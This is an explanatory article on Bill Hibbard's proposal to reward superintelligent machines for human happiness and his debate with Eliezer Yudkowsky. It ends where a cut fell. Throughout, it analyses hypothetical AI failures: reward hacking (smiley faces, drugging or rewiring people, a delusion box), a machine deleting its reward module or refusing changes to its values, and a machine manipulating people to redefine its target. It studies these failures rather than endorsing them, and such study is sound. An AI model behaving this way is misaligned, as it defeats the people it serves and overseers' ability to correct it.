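# Bill Hibbard's Super-Intelligent Machines and his dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky over machines rewarded by human happiness

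## Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness

Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) is a three-page magazine column about how to keep very capable machines from harming people. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected people to eventually build superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. He proposed that such machines learn from one kind of reward, human happiness, and that democratic governments require this by law. A book of the same title followed in 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, replied that a machine built this way would destroy the people it was meant to make happy. The two argued about this, mostly online, between 2002 and 2008.

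Hibbard worked on weather graphics before he wrote about machine intelligence, an interest he dated to a course he took in 1969. According to ACM SIGGRAPH's profile *William (Bill) L. Hibbard*, he earned a mathematics degree in 1970 and a master's in computer science in 1974, and worked at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center from 1978. There he was the principal author of Vis5D, a program that turns numerical weather simulations into interactive three-dimensional animations.

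In 2001 Yudkowsky was self-taught and in his early twenties. The year before, he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In these debates, the singularity is the time when machine intelligence rapidly passes human intelligence and transforms society. He had also started SL4, a mailing list for people who already took that prospect seriously. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. Yudkowsky called his research goal Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals stay good for humanity even as it rewrites itself. Hibbard was not on the list when his book came up there in October 2002. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had posted Hibbard's four-point summary of the book, and Hibbard asked Goertzel to forward his answer to the first critic.

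### Learning from labels and learning from reward

Hibbard's design uses two kinds of machine learning, which a robot cook can illustrate. In supervised learning, a program learns to sort new photographs of diners by studying thousands that people have labeled "pleased" or "displeased". In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out recipes and receives a reward when a diner looks pleased, which makes it more likely to cook the same way again, or a penalty when a diner looks displeased, which makes it less likely to. Hibbard used the term "reinforcement value" for what a system is rewarded for. He often called it an "emotion" instead, a usage he said he took from the neuroscientists Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman.

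The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier action deserves the blame or credit for a later result. If a robot oversalts the soup at four, burns the bread at six and serves the meal late, and the diner grimaces at eight, the robot has to work out which mistake caused the grimace. The problem gets harder as the delays lengthen and the possible causes multiply. In *Why Are We Conscious?*, a 2002 conference poster, Hibbard called it the central problem for intelligent organisms and robots.

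### The 2001 column

The column was an instalment of VisFiles, Hibbard's regular series in *Computer Graphics*, a periodical of the Association for Computing Machinery's graphics group, SIGGRAPH. VisFiles normally dealt with visualization. Hibbard justified the change of subject by citing a keynote on intelligent machines that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave at the SIGGRAPH 2000 conference. The keynote was so popular that the organisers asked Kurzweil back the next day.

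Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about 30 years. Hibbard thought this too optimistic and said about 100, a figure he repeated in the book. He expected them eventually because brain injuries, brain imaging and electrical stimulation all show that mental behaviour varies with the physical state of the brain. Hibbard argued that these correlations would be absurd coincidences if brains did not explain minds, and that if minds do have physical explanations, people will eventually learn to build them. This argument supports the possibility of intelligent machines but does not favour 100 years over 30, and Hibbard offered the date only as his own judgement.

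In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky quoted the column's central passage and said it had appeared "in a peer-reviewed journal", as proof that he was not attacking a straw man. The column almost certainly had no peer review in the usual sense. Hibbard calls it a column in its first sentence and in his list of his own writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. The column summarises a draft of his book and invites readers' comments. In his bibliography of the periodical, Nelson Beebe (2017) places it on pages 11 to 13 of the February 2001 issue, between pieces by two other regular contributors, one on computer games and one on visual thinkers. Beebe does call *Computer Graphics* a journal, and none of this evidence establishes its refereeing policy. The mistake does little to weaken Yudkowsky's larger point, because Hibbard plainly meant what he wrote. He says in his list that the column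 "defines my basic position", and in the preface to the book, *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), he thanks the publisher's reviewers for reading drafts.

### Why rewards and not laws

Hibbard worried about a machine that knows everybody. A person can know perhaps 200 others well. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to develop in internet servers. Because the value of a network rises roughly with the square of the number of people on it (Metcalfe's law), he expected one or a few very large minds to end up in close contact with billions of people. In a 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he wrote that such a mind could manipulate society in ways no human would ever understand.

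The familiar safeguard was Isaac Asimov's three laws, from a 1942 story. A robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey humans unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. He imagined "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In the 2002 paper, he argued that there is no safeguard if the machines interpret their own laws. If humans do it, the complexity of the cases will overwhelm them, because the cases come from minds far more intelligent than theirs.

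Hibbard's alternative starts from a failure in AI research. Programmers had tried to produce intelligent behaviour by writing rules, in what they called expert systems, but Hibbard thought the real world had proved too complicated for any fixed set of rules. Brains learn their behaviour, and learning needs values that mark some results as good and others as bad. Legal judgement is an intelligent behaviour, so a machine would have to learn it too, guided by whatever values it had. On this view, how a machine applies a law depends on its reward, so a designer who wants safe behaviour should work on the reward.

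James Rogers, the SL4 member who answered Goertzel's post, called the premise nonsensical. He argued that a system must already be intelligent before it can learn anything, and that programmers can write intelligent behaviour by hand. In his reply, *Re: New Singularity-relevant book* (2002), Hibbard agreed that nobody learns intelligence but said his claim was about intelligent *behaviours*. He also conceded that "cannot" was too strong a word for programmed behaviour, though he held to it for practical purposes. Rogers did think that rewarding a machine for something outside itself, such as human happiness, was much smarter than copying animal drives.

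The argument works against rules as a complete solution, but it does less to show that rewards avoid the same problem, since "happiness" is about as ambiguous as "harm" and somebody has to judge what counts. Hibbard answered that nobody would need to write a definition, because machines would learn to recognise happiness from people. Yudkowsky's best-known objection to this step was that the machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

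### The design

The column sets out the construction in a single paragraph. In order, it goes like this:

1. Engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Hibbard does not name a technique, but Yudkowsky took him to mean supervised learning, and it is hard to read the passage otherwise.
2. Engineers hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate value. Happy people then bring these machines reward and unhappy people bring them penalties. The 2002 paper compares this to the innate human feelings about food and warmth: a person learns endless ways of getting dinner without ever having learned to be hungry.
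3. The complex machines learn to predict. Investors already used learning programs to forecast the prices of securities, and Hibbard wanted machines to forecast human happiness in the same way, with the forecasts themselves serving as reward. He would add forecasts of health, wealth and other measures of the quality of life.

The third step keeps the machine from pursuing only immediate happiness. For example, a cook rewarded only for how happy diners look at the table will serve a lot of cake, but if it is also rewarded for their predicted health, it has a reason to serve vegetables. Hibbard expected machines to balance immediate gratification against long-term happiness, much as people do for themselves.

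Hibbard gave no rule for weighing a smile today against a forecast of health in twenty years. It is also not obvious what keeps the forecasts accurate. The 2002 paper assumes that a machine will improve its simulations because better ones help it bring about more happiness. That works if the reward comes from happiness the machine observes. But if the machine is rewarded for happiness that it forecasts itself, a falsely optimistic forecast earns it as much reward as an accurate one.

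### Hibbard's own limits on the reward

In the column, Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because that could reward behaviour that causes the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people have a happiness of 3 and one has −2, for example, the average is 2.5, but it rises to 3 if the unhappy person dies. Hibbard's model was a mother's love for her children, in which she "values each child and focuses her energy where it is needed".

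Hibbard's aim is clear, but his design is incomplete. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one number at each moment, so someone must decide how to combine ten people's happiness into that number. Using a total can also be dangerous. In the same example, the total rises from 25 to 27 when the unhappy person dies, because the design treats unhappiness as a penalty and death removes it. A mother's love rules this out only if she values each child's survival apart from the child's mood, and Hibbard did not say how to write that into the reward.

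Love usually includes wanting to be with the loved one, and a superintelligence with that desire could be hard to get rid of. So Hibbard also suggested rewarding machines when people want to be with them, which would lead the machines to attract company without forcing it on anyone.

The strictest limit was that machines must have no values in their own interest. People would be unable to follow a superintelligent mind's thoughts, so they could not sort out the effects of any conflict between its interests and theirs. Hibbard saw that some self-interest would arise anyway, since a machine that values serving people well will also value, for example, better simulations. The 2002 paper calls such derived interests safe because they remain subordinate to human interests. That follows only if the hard-wired value tracks human interests. If the recogniser from the first step has learned something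 slightly different, the machine's interest in its own abilities will serve that instead.

A machine without self-interest cannot look after its own happiness, so Hibbard gave that duty to its makers. He used Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as a warning about a creator who abandons what he has made. He hoped the machine would need little help to be happy, because the Dalai Lama teaches that happiness comes from compassion and lack of ego, and the design called for both.

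### From *Götterdämmerung* to the 2002 book

The column summarised a book draft that Hibbard had already put online as *Götterdämmerung*, named after the Wagner opera in which the Norse gods perish and the world passes to human beings. He expected people to give superintelligent machines the role of gods, and subtitled the draft "Dawn of the Human-made Gods". The draft dated 7 April 2001 has sixteen chapters. Kluwer published the finished book in October 2002. It ran to 236 pages, according to the publisher's notice that Willard McCarty circulated as *new Kluwer books* (2002). The book has twenty chapters, and only the first kept the title *Götterdämmerung*. The chapters without an obvious counterpart in the draft cover the current state of machine intelligence (the longest in the book), brain engineering, public policy for information technology, and existing connections between brains and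 machines.

The column already discusses human minds moving into machines, through Kurzweil's idea of microscopic robots that connect to every neuron in the brain. Hibbard thought this more dangerous than building new minds, because humans are selfish. The highest recorded IQ is only about twice the average, whereas the largest computers of 2001 had perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. Minds that moved into such machines would end the rough equality of human intelligence, and people who stayed in their bodies would be at their mercy. He did not believe a ban could hold against the promise of an indefinite lifespan. Instead, he proposed applying the same design to people. The new machine brain would have love for all humans hard-wired, and constant negative reinforcement would wear away the selfish emotions the migrant brought along.

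The book does go well beyond the column in its neuroscience and in its theory of consciousness, which Hibbard also presented on the 2002 poster. The theory begins with a known partial solution to the credit assignment problem, temporal difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation, and at every step it computes an error:

δ = r + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

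Here r is the reward just received, and the discount that textbooks usually apply to later rewards is left out. Suppose a light comes on and a monkey then gets juice worth 1. At first the light means nothing to the monkey, so V(light) is 0 and the error is 1 when the juice arrives. After training, V(light) is 1, so the error is 1 when the light comes on unexpectedly and 0 when the expected juice arrives. Credit has moved back from the reward to the earliest sign of it, and by repeating this process a learner can assign credit back through a whole chain of actions. Hibbard noted that this error signal strongly resembles recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys.

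In brains, however, researchers had observed this mechanism only where delays are short and predictable. Hibbard proposed that consciousness evolved to handle the remaining cases. He argued that it is a simulator that lets a brain process experiences that are not happening. A chess player who thinks through a line of play compresses an hour's game into seconds, which brings the win or loss close enough to the move for the short-delay mechanism to work. The player can also consider many more lines than anyone could play.

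This is a reasonable account of why planning helps learning. It is a much weaker account of consciousness, since chess programs also search through future moves and few people think that makes them conscious. Hibbard had evidence that people give conscious attention to unfamiliar tasks and stop once they have learned them, which fits his theory but would also fit several others. His reward design needs only the simulator, not the theory of consciousness. He expected a superintelligent machine to have detailed models of billions of individual minds, where a human has to rely on averages, and to use them to work out what would make people happy and how to handle conflicts between them. Rogers doubted that even a very large machine would have the resources for this, and thought it would represent most people as small deviations from a typical human. However good the simulation, the machine would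 still have to score each imagined future using what the simple machines of the first step had learned to classify as happiness.

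## Whether a machine would learn what people mean by happiness

Yudkowsky's objections to Hibbard's design changed between 2002 and 2008. He first argued that the machine would get rid of its reward. He later argued that it would keep the reward but satisfy it in ways nobody wanted, which is the objection people remember.

### Deleting the reward module

The 2002 argument is about a machine that can rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky wrote that a simple system of rewards and penalties would "almost instantly short out" once it had this ability. Hibbard replied on 12 December that Yudkowsky seemed to be picturing a crude form of reinforcement learning that has no model of the world. A robust form needs a model to solve the credit assignment problem, and Hibbard thought planning would emerge from it.

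In his answer to Hibbard the same day, Yudkowsky said that he had assumed such a model all along. His argument goes like this:

1. The machine judges possible futures by how well they match its current goals.
2. Its reward module changes those goals in response to outside events.
3. If its goals change, it will work toward futures that match its current goals less well.
4. The module is therefore harmful by the machine's current standards, and a machine that can delete it will do so.

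After that, the goals stay frozen at whatever they happened to be.

Whether this works depends on what the goals are. If past rewards have given the robot cook the goal of making onion soup, it has a reason to remove the reward module, because the module will turn it toward other dishes if diners tire of the soup. But if its goal is for diners to be happy, removing the module would make them less happy, because the cook uses it to learn what they like. Yudkowsky's argument fits only the first case, and Hibbard was describing the second.

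Hibbard said something similar the next day. He argued that the machine would predict how any change to itself would affect its values, and would refrain from changes that harmed them. He compared it to a mother, who would refuse any change to her brain that would stop her loving her children. He also denied that reinforcement learning is an optional module, on the grounds that a brain that cannot predict the world perfectly always has more to learn.

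This answers the 2002 objection well, but it makes any mistake in the values more serious, since a machine that protects its values will protect wrong ones too. Yudkowsky had asked how the design would recover from a philosophical error by its programmers, for example if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. Hibbard replied to the example that getting what he wants makes him happy. More generally, he agreed that errors are a major issue for any design, and said people should approach the dangerous stage slowly and carefully.

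### The drug and the mannequins

In May 2003 Hibbard drafted a legal rule that would have made human happiness the only initial reward for powerful learning machines. The machines would detect happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that "euphoride", an imaginary pleasure drug, would satisfy this reward, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that nobody would notice the flaw in time, because the machine would appear to work for as long as it lacked the power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose if it tried.

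Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex, which has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, predicts the long-term effects of its actions. Its model of the world would link happiness to family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness to loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He gave himself as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice is a simple reward for him, yet his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

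Earlier that month Hibbard had explained how he thought simple rewards become more complex ones. In his account, a baby first loves its mother for touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and as it learns, it connects these to a detailed model of her. He expected any truly intelligent machine to develop in the same way, from simple measures of happiness to a model of long-term happiness.

A model of the world predicts what will happen but does not determine which outcome to prefer. A machine with an accurate model would predict that a loving family leads to smiles and that euphoride leads to more of them. Looking further ahead would not change this if the drug kept working. Hibbard rejects the tape recording because he cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice. If he valued only the sound, his accurate model of the world would lead him to choose the recording.

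In the 2002 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that human altruism comes from specific evolved adaptations and would not emerge from reinforcement alone. Babies may well turn simple pleasures into love because human brains are already prepared to do so. Hibbard gave no reason to expect the same of a machine without that evolutionary history.

Hibbard replied, fairly, that the argument would work against any definition of value based on what a machine can observe, and that the Singularity Institute avoided it only by leaving its own central goal without such a definition. Yudkowsky had therefore not solved the problem he raised either, though this does not rescue Hibbard's design.

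In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, suggested that a machine rewarded for human happiness would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the reward should be long-term life satisfaction. He said most people would not see that in someone whose pleasure centres were permanently on, and neither would the machine. He asked why a machine with a model of people as good as Powell's would do something Powell could see they would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine cared only about what makes them happy.

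Hibbard responded that people express their emotions partly through what they say and the whole way they live. That makes the reward much broader than a smile. It also means the reward has to capture everything people would count as a satisfying life, and someone still has to get that into the machine.

### The tank story and the smiley faces

The dispute sharpened that same month, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The finished chapter, Yudkowsky (2007), uses Hibbard's 2001 column as its example of technical failure, in which a program runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers expected.

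The chapter illustrates this with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted the other 100 photographs correctly. But in the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

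The tank story is probably untrue. Yudkowsky said he could not find a first-hand report of it. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen collected contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some, the network detects the angle of the shadows, and in one told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, it detects a difference in how a laboratory developed the film. Branwen thinks the story probably began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. He accepts that networks sometimes learn the wrong feature, but thinks the story exaggerates the danger. The story illustrates Yudkowsky's point but is not evidence of how often the problem occurs.

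Yudkowsky then applied the story to smiles. A network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If this network supplied a superintelligence's reward, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, people would also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and smiley faces would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) more bluntly accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. He also asked Yudkowsky to say whether he thought reinforcement learning would fail at intelligence or at friendliness.

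Yudkowsky said he meant that reinforcement learning was not enough for friendliness, though he doubted it was enough for intelligence either. Hibbard replied that a system that is not intelligent is no threat, so its friendliness would not matter. He added that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem and covers many possible algorithms, including ones nobody has invented. This is true, but it gives no reason to think that an unknown algorithm will avoid the failure. Yudkowsky had already complained to Hibbard that one can always appeal to a different implementation that somehow lacks the problem.

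### Telling things apart and sorting them

In his best reply, on 12 June, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a superintelligence could of course tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling person. Even a very simple program can tell two images apart by checking whether they are identical. Sorting images into "yes" and "no" as people intended is a different task, because the images do not contain the intended rule. If the army had wanted a detector for cloudy days, it could have used the same photographs with the same labels and been dismayed to get a network that detected tanks.

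For example, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible images made of four pixels that are each black or white. A rule for sorting them assigns yes or no to each image, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If people label 8 of the images, 2⁸ = 256 rules fit those labels, because a rule can give either answer for each of the other 8. For any unlabeled image, 128 of these rules give yes and 128 give no.

Suppose the people want a yes whenever the top-left pixel is black, but happen to label only the 8 images in which the top-left and bottom-right pixels have the same colour. "Top-left is black" and "bottom-right is black" then both fit every label. The two rules are equally simple, but they disagree about all 8 remaining images. Further testing on images like the labelled ones would never reveal the difference, just as testing on the army's spare photographs did not. A bigger computer would not help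 either, because all 256 rules would still fit the labels, however quickly it listed them.

In his 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky made the same calculation for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. No realistic set of examples could narrow these rules down to one. A learner has to favour some rules over others before it sees any examples, a preference researchers call its inductive bias.

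This calculation applies equally to learning what a cat is, which both children and computers manage. The argument therefore needs a further reason to expect a machine's bias to differ from ours on happiness in particular. Yudkowsky thought the boundary of such a category depends on people's other values, and that people often settle it only when a new case forces them to. His example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became the subject of a bitter dispute. A machine could study any number of pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks without learning whether it was murder to switch off her life support, because nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition.

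One commenter on the post called the smiley faces one of the stupidest examples Yudkowsky could have chosen, and suggested a machine that puts a drug in the water supply to make everyone profoundly content. This example is more persuasive. Trainers could simply include smiley faces among the "no" examples, but some people might well call the drugged contentment happiness, so trainers could not settle that case just by labeling it.

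Yudkowsky's post also makes an objection that does not depend on faulty learning. Suppose the recogniser accepts exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, Yudkowsky wrote, it will tear off people's faces, fix them in permanent smiles and make endless copies. In this case the design fails because a smile is only a sign of happiness, so Hibbard's defence of the recogniser's accuracy does not answer the objection.

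### Which part of the machine is intelligent

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, defended part of Hibbard's position in the comments. He agreed that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal was too shallow to reflect the intent behind it. But he held that intelligence requires forming deep and reliable abstractions. In his view, a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal, but not because it had confused faces with happy people.

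Yudkowsky answered that this works against Hibbard's proposal. If the reward comes from smiling faces, a machine that clearly distinguishes smiles from happiness will still pursue smiles.

The 2001 text supports Yudkowsky on the charge of contradiction, because it assigns learning to recognise happiness to "relatively simple machines". The planner has the intelligence that could control the galaxy, while the mistake could lie in the recogniser, which engineers finished earlier. A robot cook may know the difference between a diner and a photograph of a diner. If its reward comes from a camera that accepts photographs, that knowledge only helps it work out that photographs earn the reward with less effort.

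By 2006 Hibbard had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that keeps learning from people, though he was still not sure that the hard-wired version would fail. He suggested that a superintelligence might realise that people would be happier in new physical forms, and modify itself so that it still recognised them as human. This is hard to reconcile with his 2002 argument that the machine would refuse changes that harmed its values. The old recogniser would not count people in new forms as people, so the machine would have no reason to modify itself to recognise them.

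Hibbard's stronger defence was that people broadly agree about how to classify things, and almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". That condition assumes much of what Yudkowsky was disputing. The machine needs some way to detect agreement, and it might count fakes, such as the tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" that Yudkowsky had already imagined. Human consensus does show that, at least in clear cases, there is something definite to learn and a capable machine could learn it, but it doesn't show how to make the reward depend on it.

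### What language models add

Language models, which learn from human writing, later made part of this dispute testable. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and would give its judgement when asked. He concluded that it was easier to specify a function that scores outcomes as people would than MIRI's researchers had claimed. Nate Soares of MIRI, for example, had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

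In Barnett's summary, the reply is that MIRI never doubted that a capable machine would understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda draws an analogy with people, who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

Barnett agrees that a machine can understand what people value without caring about it, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares. He argues that people now have something they can consult about which outcomes are good. *Magical Categories* gives his reading of the history some support, since Yudkowsky wrote there that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good". Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to handle language this well so early.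 This matters for Hibbard's design, which needs a good recogniser *before* there is a superintelligence. That now looks much more feasible than it did in 2008.

Hibbard was right that machines would learn to classify clear cases as people do. Current language models easily distinguish a galaxy of molecular smiley faces from one full of happy people. But they learned from a vast record of how people use words, a method closer to his 2006 appeal to consensus than to the simple face-readers of 2001.

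Using such a model as a reward is harder than asking it questions, because a planner searches for whatever scores highest, including plans the judge overrates by mistake. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better judgement than a human's, and says MIRI set no such standard in its older essays. But a very good judge can still be unsafe to optimise against. Suppose it wrongly gives top marks to one plan in 10,000. Someone who checks 100 plans at random has a 99% chance of finding no such error, while a planner that compares a million plans will come across about 100. If only 10 of the million plans truly deserve top marks, and the planner picks at random among the top scorers, it will choose a bad plan ten times out of eleven. Making the planner more intelligent would not improve those odds, though making the judge more accurate would.

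## How Hibbard revised the proposal and what error he admitted

Hibbard revised his design twice before giving it up. In 2004 he let the machine keep learning what happiness looks like, and over the next four years he narrowed the kind of happiness it should pursue. In 2012 he decided the design had a flaw that neither change had addressed, and published a replacement.

### A recogniser that keeps learning

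In the 2001 design, engineers taught simple machines to recognise happiness and then froze the result. Hibbard came to think this unsafe, because intelligent machines would change the world and the people in it. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a 2004 symposium paper, he proposed two sets of learning processes instead:

- One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness. Its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises as human.
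- The other set learns how to act in the world. Its reward is human happiness, as the first set recognises it.

A robot cook built this way would keep asking diners whether it had read their faces correctly and use the corrected readings to decide what to cook.

In June 2006 Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticise this version in his book chapter instead of the 2001 version. Yudkowsky declined because he wanted a clear published example of a mistake, found no equally readable passage in the 2004 paper, and thought the new design had the same flaw. He told Hibbard that tiny speakers chirping approval might fool it, just as tiny smiley faces might fool the old one. He offered to mention the new two-layer system in a footnote.

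Yudkowsky was right that the flaw remains, since someone still has to teach the machine what counts as a person agreeing. The check is also circular, because the machine's current list of humans determines who can correct that list. If the list wrongly includes talking dolls, their recorded approval will help keep them on it.

Continual learning lets people correct mistakes they notice while the machine is still weak, but it also allows the machine to change its own standard by influencing people. If the cook persuades diners that feeling drowsy after dinner is happiness, the first set of processes will learn the new definition and the second will serve heavier food.

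### From pleasure to life satisfaction

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, an online essay from July 2005, Hibbard said that machines should value expressions of long-term life satisfaction over immediate pleasure. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, which holds that people find happiness by having a purpose outside their own pleasure rather than by chasing immediate pleasure.

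The machine would need good models of what causes lasting satisfaction, and a discount rate that gives the distant future a lot of weight. Suppose a drug gives someone 10 units of happiness today but takes away 1 unit in each of the next 20 years. If each year of delay cuts the weight of a reward by 10%, the later losses add up to about 7.9, so the machine will supply the drug. At 1% a year, they add up to about 18, and it won't.

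In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) extended this into a general social contract. Any mind with intelligence far above the normal human level, including an enhanced human mind, would have to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. It could add computing power only when it predicted that the gain in accuracy would make others happier overall.

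A low discount rate does not help if the pleasure never wears off, as in Robin Lee Powell's example of a machine that keeps people's pleasure centres switched on. When Hibbard pointed to long-term life satisfaction, Powell replied that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

This version of the objection is harder to answer. Hibbard replied by listing signs by which people recognise a satisfied life, including physical and social activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation. But a sufficiently capable machine might produce all of these signs by altering people's brains, and an observer looking for them would see nothing wrong. Hibbard also expected the signs to change as people evolved and wanted the machine to keep relearning them, so it would then be learning what satisfaction is from the people it had altered.

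Powell thought that no revision could make happiness sufficient as a machine's only motive. Hibbard was open to adding other motives, but he suspected that a wish for universal happiness already amounted to sympathy and liking, and that a moral system would develop from these as the machine dealt with people.

### Combining many people's happiness

During the same argument, Hibbard listed six conditions for a fair test of his idea. Three concern the machine's knowledge: it recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, it models what makes each person happy in the long term, and it models how people affect one another's happiness. The others say how to combine the happiness of different people:

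- People who have died count at the most unhappy value.
- The method of combining, such as averaging, gives no reward for a simple increase or decrease in the number of people.
- Unhappiness weighs more than happiness.

For example, suppose three people have a happiness of 9, 9 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 6.7. If the machine kills the third person and leaves them out of the average, it rises to 9. If the machine has to keep counting them at 0, the average falls to 6, so the machine no longer gains by killing them.

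Averaging works less well for births. Adding a fourth person with a happiness of 9 raises the average from 6.7 to 7.25 without helping the person whose happiness is 2. The machine can therefore increase its reward by creating people who are unusually easy to please, though not by creating people of average happiness.

In the 2005 essay, Hibbard instead proposed that machines maximise the happiness of the least happy people, based on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that society should do the most for its worst-off members. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rule about the dead, because after the first death the lowest value is always 0 and nothing the machine does for the living can raise it. Hibbard noticed the related problem that one inconsolable person could keep the machine from serving anyone else. His other versions avoid both problems by giving unhappiness extra weight.

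Yudkowsky dismissed the six conditions as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". They do settle some questions about how to add up happiness, but he was objecting to how the machine would measure it.

### The admission

Hibbard withdrew the design in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, a short note dated September 2012. The error, he wrote, is that "the AI will maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" so that it can more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He called this a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and credited Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey with describing that problem. He said that his 2001, 2004 and 2008 publications all contained the idea and that a new paper superseded it.

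In the note, Hibbard still regarded the smiley-face argument as mistaken, and said that admitting the "true error" made it moot.

This position is consistent because the two failures have different causes. The smiley faces result only if the recogniser mistakes other things for happy people, while the error Hibbard admitted can happen even when the recogniser works perfectly. For example, a machine cooking for a fussy diner could spend years improving its recipes, or it could alter the diner's brain so that dry toast brings real and lasting contentment.

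Powell's objection, which the note does not mention, was much closer to the error Hibbard admitted than the smiley-face argument was. Yudkowsky's imaginary drug euphoride, which also works by changing people, was much closer too. The smiley-face argument is moot in the sense that no one still defended the proposal it targeted. But it raised the question of whether a machine will learn the category its makers intended, which applies to any design that learns what people value, including Hibbard's replacement.

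### Stopping the machine from fooling itself

Hibbard had already been working on a related problem called self-delusion, in which an agent gets its reward by tampering with its own observations so that they indicate success. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had studied this in 2011 using an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent change what it observes. They argued that a reinforcement-learning agent would use the box because it could then receive maximum reward constantly, which is more than it could earn without tampering. This is wireheading of the machine's own reward signal, whereas Powell's example involved the human brain's pleasure centres.

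Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a different kind of utility function, the rule that gives each possible history a number for the agent to make as high as possible. His version scores the state of the world according to the agent's model, and not the observations themselves. He used his dogs as an example. They were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they were, not about what he could see. The definition is:

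u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over all z

Here h is the agent's history of actions and observations, q is the model it has learned, and z is one possible history of the hidden parts of the world. The agent scores each z and weights the score by that z's probability. Since h includes its actions, the agent can take into account that it switched on the box and that it can learn nothing from what it sees afterwards.

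In one of the paper's two examples, the agent directly observes a variable that is randomly set to true or false every four steps. At each step the agent guesses the variable's next value, and it scores 1 if the guess is right. If it keeps watching the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses the box, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. If the score had depended on matching what the agent saw, it could have used the box to make what it saw agree with its guesses and scored 1 every time.

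Hibbard acknowledged that two examples do not prove the general case. The argument also requires a world with some randomness, because an agent that can predict everything has no reason to keep observing it. The designers must also specify what they care about, such as "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned its model, and hope that something in the model will match.

This does not prevent the error Hibbard admitted in September. If the machine alters someone's brain to make them content, their contentment is real, and an accurate model will include it.

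### Judging the future by present values

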